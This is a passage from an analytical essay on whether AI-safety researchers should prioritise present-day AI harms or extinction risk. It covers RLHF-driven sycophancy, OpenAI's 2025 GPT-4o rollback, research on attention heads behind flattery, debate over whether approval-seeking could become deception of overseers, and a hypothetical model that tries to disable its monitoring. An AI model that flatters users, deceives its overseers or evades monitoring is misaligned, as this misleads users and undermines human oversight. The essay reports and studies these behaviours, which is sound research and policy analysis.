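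The usual explanation starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training chatbots:

1. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer.
2. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices.
3. They then adjust the chatbot so that it gives answers the reward model scores highly.

If human raters tend to choose answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the chatbot learns to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies a bias in raters and proves that it predicts when the learned reward will favour agreement over correctness.

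A simplified textbook model of RLHF shows how a small bias can grow. Suppose that the chatbot can either correct a user's mistake or agree with it. Then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × exp(d/β)

where d is the extra reward for agreeing, and β measures how strongly the engineers hold the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. If raters prefer the agreeable answer 55 per cent of the time, the reward model will learn a d of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Suppose the chatbot agreed with mistakes 20 per cent of the time before training. With β at 0.1, it will agree 65 per cent of the time afterwards. With β at 0.05, which means harder training on the same reward, it will agree 93 per cent of the time. The figures are invented, but they show how raters with only a slight weakness for flattery can produce a chatbot that flatters nearly always.

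OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, engineers had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the changes had weakened the main reward signal. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* reproduces a comment by Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

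Sycophancy affects more than one company's models. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which users stated a wrong opinion, using wording such as "I believe the answer is X". Models from seven families agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7 per cent of the time on average, with rates from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent. The same paper reports research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. The second finding matters more for extreme AI risk, because it means the people best placed to notice sycophancy may reward it.

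### From flattery to deception

There is good evidence that training on approval can make a model tell people what they want to hear. It is a further claim that the same pressure would lead a much more capable system to deceive its overseers about things they cannot check. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on the safety of very advanced AI, comes close to making that claim. It describes sycophancy as approval-seeking taught by alignment training itself, and notes that it can get worse with larger models and more RLHF. It concludes that engineers must change what they train models to pursue, because better instructions will not be enough.

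Other researchers doubt that the behaviour should be called sycophancy, because the word implies a purpose. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) prefers "complacent", which does not suggest a plan to flatter. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) finds that alignment researchers use "sycophancy" loosely, and mentions two who renamed the behaviour "agreeableness bias" between drafts of their paper. A model could agree with a false statement simply because agreement was common in its training, without having anything like a wish for approval.

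Some of the most feared failures may also come from a different kind of training. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* discusses systems that developers reward for results on long real-world tasks, where gathering resources and power would help with almost any goal. Its author had estimated a 20 to 25 per cent chance that this would be catastrophic. A chatbot that learns to praise bad poems gives only limited evidence about that danger, because nobody trained it on tasks where power was useful.

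The tools for studying the two problems overlap. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a small number of attention heads, components that move information from one part of a text to another, that pass on a user's opinion. Early in processing, these heads carry the opinion to the end of the prompt, where it biases the answer the model retrieves. When the researchers disabled the heads, sycophancy fell substantially and factual accuracy remained largely intact. Earlier work cited in *A Rational Analysis* had traced sycophancy to late stages of processing. The two results may be compatible, since a signal that enters early can take effect late, but the mechanism may not be fully understood.

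Two members of the team belong to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, so people in AI safety are already doing this kind of work. They are well suited to it because few civil-rights lawyers have the technical skills to find an attention head in a model, and a company whose customers like flattery has mixed reasons to remove it from its models.

Sycophancy, however, is an unusually favourable example. The hiring software also learned the wrong thing from human judgements, and the eight researchers might learn something about badly chosen objectives by tracing how it ranks applicants. But it does not talk to the managers who chose it or adapt to what they believe, so it would be a poor system for studying deception. The technical argument supports work only on present-day harms that make good experiments, which may not be the ones that hurt people most. It does not support work on retraining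 or unemployment pay.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe from AI at 10 to 20 per cent, accepts much of this case. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022), he writes that techniques tried on existing systems can "motivate and ground empirical research". But he is mainly warning about the reputation of alignment, by which he means the technical problem of building systems that try to do what their designers want. A company can use alignment techniques to make a chatbot refuse sexual jokes or avoid politics. If people find such chatbots irritating, they may come to think alignment means making AI inoffensive, and turn against the research meant to prevent a catastrophe.

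The replies to the post include some anecdotal evidence of what Christiano feared. One commenter complained that alignment had turned into forcing AI to express the correct politics, and asked whether anyone still cared about extinction. Another described a backlash against the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0 after its makers removed sexual images from the training data, and knew of someone who had bought expensive hardware to retrain it.

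Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, argues that present-day applications of AI matter for their own sake, and that making them go well would produce methods and laws that could later be used for more dangerous systems. For example, self-driving cars need ways to detect unfamiliar situations, and recommender systems, which choose what users see next, need to distinguish what people want from what they click on. Laws against discriminatory software could create auditors and paperwork that would also slow the release of a dangerous model. Casper also thinks that neglecting such work loses the field allies and provokes much more backlash than making chatbots inoffensive.

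It is uncertain how far the methods would carry over. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian has usually misread the road rather than behaved deceptively during testing. Better sensors and more varied training might fix the car but do nothing about a system that behaves well because it detects that it is being watched. One commenter on Casper's post said that research on deception and on the theory of intelligent agents would be hard to do in a field that worked only on current applications. Another noted that Redwood Research, an AI-safety group, had worked on stopping language models from describing physical injury, which academics outside AI safety had also studied for years. The two fields therefore have some common ground, but Redwood was not the only group able to do this work.

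Making AI more reliable also makes it more useful to businesses and armies, which may then spend more on developing it. Casper does not discuss this further drawback. Christiano's *AI alignment topics*, a short guide for people seeking grants, addresses it by asking for work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general. The guide also excludes short-term problems. A cure for sycophancy might meet the first condition but fail the second if the applicant described sycophancy as a consumer complaint.

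Christiano and Casper therefore disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. Both would let a safety group experiment on present systems. Christiano wants the group to say plainly why it is doing so, and not to let a more polite chatbot be mistaken for progress in preventing extinction. The eight researchers could follow that advice and still accept the hiring offer, provided they could name something they would learn from the audit about deceptive AI.

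### Present harms as risk factors

The causal argument starts from the idea of a risk factor, something that may not cause a catastrophe by itself but makes one more likely or harder to survive. The standard example is a war between great powers, which humanity might survive but which might tempt governments to use or develop terrible weapons. The argument does not require present systems to resemble future ones.

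Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI already acts in this way, without any need for machines of human-level intelligence. They trace several routes:

| What AI does | How that could raise the danger | Catastrophe it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Intensifies rivalry between states | Governments race, neglect precautions and may go to war | Nuclear or biological war, or an AI nobody can control |
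| Spreads falsehood and division on social media | People reject health advice, and politicians stop compromising | Pandemics and climate change |
| Makes mass surveillance cheap | A repressive government becomes very hard to remove | Permanent dictatorship |
| Enriches technology companies | Companies lobby against regulation | Any that governments must act to prevent |
| Helps people design molecules | An attacker makes a dangerous pathogen | Engineered pandemics |
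| Uses a great deal of energy | Training adds to carbon emissions | Climate change |

The first half of each route has much better support than the second. By 2022 researchers had documented the spread of AI surveillance to democracies as well as dictatorships, and false claims about COVID-19 were visibly circulating on social media. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen themselves call it a hypothesis that such things could lead to an unrecoverable global disaster. They think rivalry between states may matter most because it bears on five of their six sources of risk, but they describe such deductions from their diagram as "speculative at best".

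Two numbers would help to decide whether an AI-safety group should work on one of these routes:

reduction in the risk of catastrophe = a × b

Here a is how far the group's work lowers the chance of the risk factor, and b is how much the factor raises the chance of catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that extreme political division would raise the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and that a year's work would make such division less likely by a tenth of a percentage point. The work would then lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If a year of research on deceptive AI lowered it by 1 in 10,000, the research would do ten times as much good. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give reasons to think that b is above zero but do not estimate its size. The size of a depends on who does the work. Diplomats, for example, can probably do more than AI researchers to reduce rivalry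 between states.

Not every present-day harm is a plausible risk factor, either. Biased hiring software, for example, is not among their routes. Someone could probably construct a route in which unfair rejections cause resentment that weakens democracy, but each added step would make b smaller. This makes it hard to use the argument to defend work on present-day harms in general.

### A catastrophe by accumulation

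*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an accumulative kind of catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse. People usually imagine a decisive kind, in which one superintelligent system suddenly overpowers humanity.

The argument uses ideas from the study of complex systems. A disturbance in one system, such as a fault in trading software, spreads to whatever depends on that system. It may grow as it spreads, because other systems react to the error and add to it. If enough strain has built up, a small further disturbance can push the whole system past a threshold, causing it to fail suddenly.

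Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 per cent own over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made it hard to believe anything, and surveillance has made people afraid to speak. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments are too busy with crises and broken infrastructure at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

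Each event in the story is imaginable, but the claim that humanity would never recover is doubtful. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending the human race, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. But COVID-19 is a better example of how quickly trouble spreads than of permanent collapse, since the world's economies began to recover within a few years. Kasirzadeh also leaves the value of the critical thresholds to other work, and calls for simulations to test the hypothesis. Without a rough estimate of where a threshold lies, it is hard to know whether reducing deepfakes by a tenth would make any difference to humanity's survival.

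If the hypothesis is right, much of the work would go to existing institutions. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they learn, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. Existing regulators already have expertise in their sectors; an energy regulator, for example, knows more about power grids than an AI-safety group like MIRI does. AI-safety groups might still be useful for risks that cross sectors, because a bank regulator has no particular reason to ask what a wave of deepfakes would do during a blackout.

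### Jobs and human control

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, argue against leaving job loss to others, though it seemed to be the clearest case for doing so. They cite research on online labour markets in which weekly advertisements for writing and coding jobs fell by 21 per cent, compared with those for more manual work, after ChatGPT appeared. Advertisements for image-making fell by 17 per cent after image generators arrived.

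Hazra and colleagues make the link to extreme AI risk by arguing that people influence society partly by being needed. A government that depends on its citizens' labour has a reason to listen to them, and that reason weakens if machines do the work. They also cite Kasirzadeh in reply to those who would reserve AI safety for catastrophes, arguing that falling prosperity and growing inequality could build up into one. The fall in advertisements has been measured in particular markets, but the loss of human control is a forecast that depends on far more automation than has been measured there. Hazra and colleagues rightly add that people are bad at judging distant catastrophes, but this counts equally against their own prediction.

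Hazra and colleagues want AI researchers to keep job loss in mind when they build automated systems, but much of what they recommend would fall to others. Governments would expand unemployment insurance and retraining, companies would pay royalties to the writers and artists whose work they train on, and unions would bargain over the use of AI. A smaller part of the work needs technical skill, such as detecting machine-written text and auditing the data behind a model. Hazra and colleagues also want hidden marks in AI-generated content, which they say companies are slow to add because each fears its product will seem worse than a rival's. Researchers could improve the marks, but making every company use them would take a law. Hazra and colleagues also want developers to publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. AI-safety groups might disagree, because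 anyone who has the weights can try to remove the model's safeguards.

Another connection is that the same AI systems could cause both unemployment and extinction, as Grace (2026) argues in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*. If companies build AI that does everything better than people, let it act independently, and fail to give it the right goals, it would outcompete people for jobs. It would also be better at investing, politics and persuasion, so people would lose their other ways of getting resources and influence. Grace finds it implausible that humans could be unemployable and still do well at political strategy. She compares asking whether someone fears unemployment or extinction more to asking whether a driver wears a seatbelt to avoid going through the windscreen or to avoid dying.

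Yudkowsky used much the same forecast to dismiss questions about the job market. Grace uses it to tell people who worry about their jobs that they already have a reason to worry about extinction. The forecast is an assumption in both cases. Grace also concedes that either disaster could happen without the other. AI that cared about people could take all the jobs and leave everyone alive, and a hostile system could kill everyone before unemployment rose. If people lost only their jobs, it would be an "excruciating upheaval", but they would probably survive.

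The seatbelt comparison also shows that the argument favours work on the shared source of different harms. A seatbelt prevents both injuries because it deals with what happens in the crash. Retraining and unemployment pay deal with only one result of losing control to machines, and would not change the machines' goals. The argument has little relevance to an illustrator who has lost commissions to today's image generators, which are far from outdoing people at everything. If Grace is right, the eight researchers may do most for people's jobs in the long run by turning down the hiring offer and continuing to study deceptive AI.

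## The case for putting present-day harms first, under other leadership

Many critics of AI-safety organisations would also want the eight researchers to decline the hiring offer, because they don't want those researchers in charge of the work. They would rather the foundation paid a civil-rights group that already knows the rejected applicants, and let that group decide whether it needs someone to test the software. These critics object to the usual question because it makes extreme AI risk the main business and harm to living people an optional extra. They want present-day harms to come first, and they do not want groups founded to prevent extinction to set the agenda or take the money.

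A prominent statement of this view came three days after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023. The letter had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, and four of the paper's authors objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought its talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from companies that were already exploiting workers, taking other people's data, filling the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They called longtermism, the idea that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions, a "dangerous ideology". They wanted laws to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what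 their products produce.

### Documented harm and speculative harm

Present-day harms have known victims. An essay in Scientific American lists wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software, and contrasts these with the "imagined" danger of extinction. A court can hear from someone the police wrongly arrested, and a regulator can check whether a remedy worked, but neither is possible yet for a takeover by superintelligent AI.

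Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the fullest reasons for thinking such a takeover "extremely unlikely" in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. They are three Canadian academics and a Google vice president. They argue that a superintelligence would have good reason to keep us alive, because it would need people to supply its electricity, chips and repairs, much as we need plants for oxygen. That would change only if machines ran the whole economy, from the mines to the chip factories. People could see the danger and stop at every large step in that direction. They could also stop before giving an AI control of weapons of mass destruction.

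The checkpoints are less reassuring if the machine is much cleverer than the people guarding them. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, accept that people can choose not to build a superintelligence, but doubt that they could control one afterwards, because it might persuade or trick them into giving it what it needs. Richards and colleagues foresaw this objection and answer that the best preparation is to fight the scams people already run with AI. That would help against scams, but it is uncertain how much it would help against a superintelligence.

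Richards and colleagues argue that a remote danger does not deserve priority just because it could kill everyone. They compare the opposite view to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation makes belief in God rational however unlikely God is. Damnation is an infinite loss, and an infinite loss multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinite. They point out that governments spend relatively little on deflecting asteroids, even though a large one could wipe us out, because a strike is improbable and climate change is more pressing.

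In 2023, *Nature*'s editors described warnings of extinction as "fearmongering narratives" in *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The philosopher Price (2024) replies in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, managers overruled engineers who had warned that seals on its booster rockets might fail in the cold. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price suggests this as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of AI ending the human species. *Nature*'s editors could not have known that the risk was below that limit.

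Which harms should come first depends heavily on the probability of extinction, even if we leave out infinities and future generations. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, far more than anybody attributes to AI today. At Price's limit of 1 in 10 million, it amounts to 800, and someone could reasonably put wrongful arrests and deepfake abuse first. The asteroid comparison works only towards the lower end of this range, and Christiano's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent for an irreversible catastrophe is far higher.

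Price and the *Noema* essayists disagree less than they may appear to. Richards and colleagues want some research on extinction to continue, and object only to making it a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Price shows that nobody should ignore the danger, but not that it should come first. Which problem should come first also depends on how much one more researcher could reduce each.

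Richards and colleagues also claim that giving priority to extinction may weaken our response to known harms, but that "the converse is not true". This asymmetry is harder to defend. If money and attention are finite, as they say, a year spent auditing hiring software takes resources away from work on deceptive AI. The asymmetry would hold only if work on present-day harms also dealt with most of the extreme risk.

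### Objections to the arithmetic

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) reject this kind of calculation in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a paper for AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how automated systems affect people. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but opposes making artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level abilities across most tasks) the sole focus of policy.

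Their first complaint is false precision. We can measure how often a coin lands heads by tossing it repeatedly, but a survey of experts about superintelligence collects personal judgements. Price answers that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that people who cannot postpone a decision have to use rough estimates. This seems to justify using an estimate, but it gives no reason to trust one to within a factor of ten, and disagreements of that size can change which problem looks more important.

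Loi and colleagues also object that expected-value calculations cannot account for dignity or rights. On a rights-based view, a company may not discriminate against job applicants merely because the money it saves would do more good elsewhere. But this view does not give the applicants priority, because a company that risks killing everyone also violates people's rights.

Finally, Loi and colleagues suspect that longtermists favour dangers whose causal chains are short and easy to model. Human rights violations could erode democracy, leave governments unable to cooperate, and so make the world helpless against a catastrophe. They call this path "comparably plausible" to one that starts with misaligned AI. They may be right, but this is itself a rough comparison of probabilities, without even a survey behind it. They acknowledge that it would take empirical research to show how common the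 suspected bias is and what effects it has.

### Who should define the problem

Gebru and three colleagues agreed with the pause letter that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide what happens with AI. They did not want academics to decide either, because they considered many academics financially dependent on Silicon Valley. They wanted a say for migrants tracked by governments at borders, workers traumatised by filtering chatbot output, and artists and gig workers who are losing income. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, as saying that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have".

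The argument is practical as well as moral. On their own, the eight researchers would probably measure whether the software ranks women below equally qualified men. The women might care more about being told why they were rejected, or reaching a person who could reverse the decision. A team that never spoke to them could fix the ranking without addressing either concern.

In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro try to test whether AI safety leaves such people out. They start from the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats the white, well-off man as if he represented all of humanity. They suspect AI safety does something similar, because it regards extinction as a catastrophe but classes harm to Black people as bias. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew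 from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the papers and overtook ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and only 11 per cent mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers.

Some of that contrast comes from how Silva and Oduro classified the papers. They put each paper in only one class, defining ethics as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, and safety as research on misalignment, misuse and loss of control. A paper about racist errors in a language model would therefore tend to count as ethics even if its authors called it safety. The growth in safety research is better evidence that the field's priorities matter. So are the policies in which AI developers say when a dangerous model would require extra safeguards. Silva and Oduro observe that most of these policies have no trigger for discrimination, though NVIDIA's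 and Cohere's cover it.

They are less careful with Geoffrey Hinton. They quote him as saying that superintelligence is a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination, but omit the rest of his sentence, in which he added that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". Häggström had already criticised an earlier paper by Gebru and Émile Torres for the same omission.

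Affected people who are given a say may not choose to put present-day harms first. Extinction would affect everyone, and some of the rejected applicants may well fear it. The principle that affected people should have a say supports public control of AI better than it supports any particular order of priorities. It also raises a question about the critics' own organisations, because studying gig workers does not by itself entitle a watchdog to speak for them.

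### Why a company might advertise its own dangers

When a company calls its product dangerous, it also implies that the product is powerful. The *Nature* editorial argued that fear of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, weakens the case for regulating the industry and lets a small group of executives dominate the debate. Gebru and colleagues added that talk of digital minds shifts responsibility from the companies to their software. Loi and colleagues think extinction is also a convenient risk for companies to worry about, because their profits are safe if they keep superintelligence under control and no longer matter if they fail. A law about the products they sell now could cost them money straight away.

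Gebru still held this view in October 2026. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that executives market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" and lobby to police themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* similarly describes extinction as a story the industry has imposed.

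Swoboda and colleagues break the "distraction argument" into two premises: that talk of extreme risk has four effects on business and politics, and that these effects distract from real harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extreme risk caused it, and whether it would distract anybody.

| Claimed effect of talk about extreme risk | What Swoboda and colleagues reply |
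|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment in generative AI did soar, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
| Executives dominate the debate and ask to regulate themselves | Rich industries often do this, and tobacco and energy firms did it by playing risks down |
| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | There is little evidence of a consistent pattern, and Google quickly withdrew an image generator over present faults |
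| Politicians legislate for future AI | California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk |

They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that some distraction is possible. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Their examples show that politicians can deal with present-day harms while others talk about extinction, but a handful of examples cannot show how much more politicians would otherwise have done. The reply about companies is also weaker now. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were publicly warning of the dangers and calling for a pause, so the pattern is easier to find.

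Companies can also make use of the argument for focusing on current problems. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved our full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. One of the *Noema* essayists works for Google. This doesn't prove bad faith, but it makes it hard to dismiss either position on the grounds that it suits the industry.

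### The organisers' reply

The extinction statement of May 2023 asked governments to treat AI as a danger comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. Brauner and Chan (2023), two volunteers who helped write it and collect signatures, answered its critics that August in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They note that most signatories, themselves included, were academics who did not work for industry. They also deny that anybody has to choose between addressing present-day harms and addressing extinction risk, because both come from systems that do not do what their makers intend and from companies and governments that adopt them in a hurry.

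One American health system used software to identify the patients who most needed extra care. The software measured need by past spending, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it underestimated how ill they were. Competition and the pursuit of efficiency make such mistakes worse. The Dutch tax authority used AI risk profiles to accuse families of fraud, and its wrongful demands for repayment pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty.

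Brauner and Chan propose four remedies: democratic oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control over critical decisions, and more money for safety and for studying AI's effects on society. These would help with both kinds of harm. They answer the charge of distraction better than the complaint about leadership, because somebody still has to decide which failures the auditors look for first. Brauner and Chan accept part of that complaint, observing that the people who depend on welfare systems had little say in automating them.

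Häggström finds that calls for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from AI ethicists, though he had expected the two camps to be equally hostile. The safety researchers he talks to seldom object to AI ethicists' work, only to being told to stop talking about extinction. People who believe they are losing money and attention have more reason to complain than people who are gaining them, so the imbalance does not by itself show that AI ethicists are the aggressors. Whether they are in fact losing money and attention is an empirical question, and Häggström thinks it is too early for them to be certain of the answer.

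### Technology fortunes

According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute more than €3.5 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor. Mitchell told Reuters that the pause letter asserted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. Critics such as Mitchell object to the power of such donors, arguing that people who made fortunes from technology should not decide which of its harms the public hears about.

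Loi and colleagues describe one way such money reaches politics. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of US senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. They call this direct institutional influence. The placement is good evidence of access, but they do not identify a decision that Katz changed.

A donor's motives are not evidence about whether AI might cause extinction, but money does affect which questions people study and who has staff present when politicians write a bill. Moving the grant to a civil-rights group would not remove this influence, because the foundation would still have chosen hiring software over, for example, deepfake abuse. In *Timnit Gebru*, an interview with Satyanarayana (2026), Gebru says she wants to separate research funding from corporations and the military altogether.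 Brauner and Chan also want much more public money for groups outside industry, so both sides could support this reform.

### If the danger is real

Häggström thinks the quarrel depends on whether extreme AI risk is real. Meredith Whittaker, an AI ethicist, has called it a "ghost story". Häggström says that if she is right, there is a strong case for moving resources to other problems, but if the risk is real, silencing people who work on it is a serious mistake. He complains that ethicists who dismiss the risk rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments that it exists.

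Some critics have inferred from people's behaviour that the risk is small. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, a reply to the extinction statement (2023), argued that industry leaders who truly feared today's systems or their immediate successors would shut down their data centres and hand everything to national governments. Richards and colleagues similarly inferred from researchers' reluctance to stop that they thought extinction improbable. This was a fair challenge to executives, but it does not apply to MIRI, which now calls for such a halt. People also continue work they believe is dangerous because they expect a rival to do it anyway.

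If AI is likely to cause extinction, the claim that documented harms always outrank extinction fails, but other parts of the view still hold. A woman whom hiring software wrongly rejected still has a claim against the employer, however dangerous a future model may be. The argument for democratic control becomes stronger, since a private company would be gambling with everyone's life. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* objects to giving private companies such power whether or not AI leads to extinction. But excluding people who study extreme risk from setting the agenda becomes much harder to defend, unless the groups that replace them are willing to study it too.

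At least one prominent digital-rights group has moved in that direction. Fight for the Future has run well-known campaigns against the use of AI in surveillance and war. In *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (14 September 2026), the group's director, Evan Greer, responds to the company heads who were calling for a pause. She says people should not trust the executives to write the rules, but should believe that the technology is dangerous. She wants strict regulation that holds companies accountable for the harm they have already done and prevents future harm. She writes that unregulated AI threatens "human rights and liberty, if not humanity itself".

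Opinion on the left was divided that day. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) urged readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argued in *The Intercept* that the choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts people from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Greer wants lawmakers to listen to independent experts and to the communities that AI affects most. Lawmakers could then still listen to the eight researchers, provided that they also listened to the rejected applicants.

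## The case for separate organisations with joint campaigns

The eight researchers could also turn down the hiring offer and still help the rejected applicants. They would keep studying deceptive AI while a civil-rights group kept representing the women, and the two groups would campaign together for any law that helped both. Nobody would have to change jobs or agree on which danger is worse.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early case for this kind of contact in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. They argued that people who worry about the long term should follow present-day issues, because the policies, research directions and working relationships that form now could affect what happens later. People who worry about present-day harms could in turn use the first group's forecasts and contingency plans. For instance, a civil-rights group that expects employers to replace hiring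 software with AI agents might ask for a law that covers both. These are good reasons for each camp to read the other's work, but they don't explain how groups with different priorities could act together.

### Agreeing on a law without agreeing on the reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose using an idea from constitutional law, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which parties agree on what to do but disagree about why. They write that such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

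Stix and Maas set two conditions for cooperation: the parties must be unlikely to settle their disagreement soon, and they must share a practical problem that cannot wait. The dispute over extreme AI risk seems to meet the first, since the two camps disagree even about what would count as evidence. The second is more debatable, because Stix and Maas admit that they are assuming AI policy is urgent and that others might contest this.

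They suggest four subjects on which the camps could agree: research that criminals could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and technology that lets authorities shape what people believe. Both camps could support the same restrictions on this last technology, one because it objects to companies and governments manipulating people now, and the other because it fears that a future government could use the same tools to make its values permanent.

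Stix and Maas base their argument for a united front partly on history. In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists who opposed missile defences kept to concrete goals, built relationships with American officials and Soviet scientists, and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled publicly in 2003, and Stix and Maas think the field missed a chance to influence policy. A few chosen cases cannot show that unity usually works. The missile-defence example also fits the AI debate poorly, because those scientists shared a theory of nuclear deterrence and set out to teach it to officials, while the two AI camps have no common theory.

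Stix and Maas describe three ways an agreement of this kind can fail. It may be brittle, because the parties never worked out where their agreement ends, and a new question can split them without warning. It may also come too soon, if both camps rush to support one policy and cut short a conversation that would have led them to a better policy. Finally, the parties may agree only on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", when they needed a certification scheme with named tests. Stix and Maas consider this the worst outcome, because the camps stop discussing their differences and still get no policy.

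*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) proposes human rights as the basis for an agreement, since writers on both present and future AI already appeal to them. That could help with the wording of a law, but a regulator with a small staff would still have to decide whether to look first at discrimination or at threats to life.

### What a reporting law would give each side

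Mandatory incident reporting is a good test of the idea. Suppose a bill would require companies to tell a public agency whenever an AI system causes serious harm or does something its makers did not intend. If one employer reported that its hiring software had ranked women too low, the civil-rights group could look for the same fault at forty other firms that use the program. The eight researchers would get a record of real failures, which companies seldom volunteer. They would also get an agency with the power to demand documents, in place before a much more dangerous model appeared.

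The allies would probably begin to disagree once somebody drafted the details:

| Question for the drafters | What the civil-rights group might want | What the eight researchers might want |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to report? | Every employer that uses AI to judge applicants | The few companies that train the most capable models |
| What is an incident? | Any harm to people, including a steady gap between men and women that no single event reveals | Near misses as well, such as a model that tries to switch off its monitoring during a test |
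| Who can read the reports? | The public, so that victims can sue | Only regulators, if the details would help an attacker |
| What does the agency investigate first? | Faults that affect many people now | Rare signs of deception or loss of control |

A broad bill could satisfy both sides on the first two questions, because a duty to report near misses takes nothing away from the women. The other two are harder because they involve limited staff. If the agency has twenty investigators, any who are studying a laboratory's failed test cannot study hiring software at the same time.

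The alliance would be most at risk when opponents offered to accept half the bill. If the bill still covered large AI companies but no longer covered employers, the researchers would have most of what they wanted and the civil-rights group would have almost nothing. Stix and Maas describe this brittleness, and the allies could reduce it by deciding beforehand which partial versions of the bill they would refuse.

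Such an offer is realistic because legislatures already pass laws aimed only at large developers. Encode AI's *New Illinois law aims to prevent AI catastrophes before they happen* reports that, from January 2027, Illinois will require large AI companies to set safety standards and be more transparent. The law mirrors parts of earlier laws in California and New York. It probably would not cover a small firm that sells hiring software.

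### Four ways of dealing with the other camp

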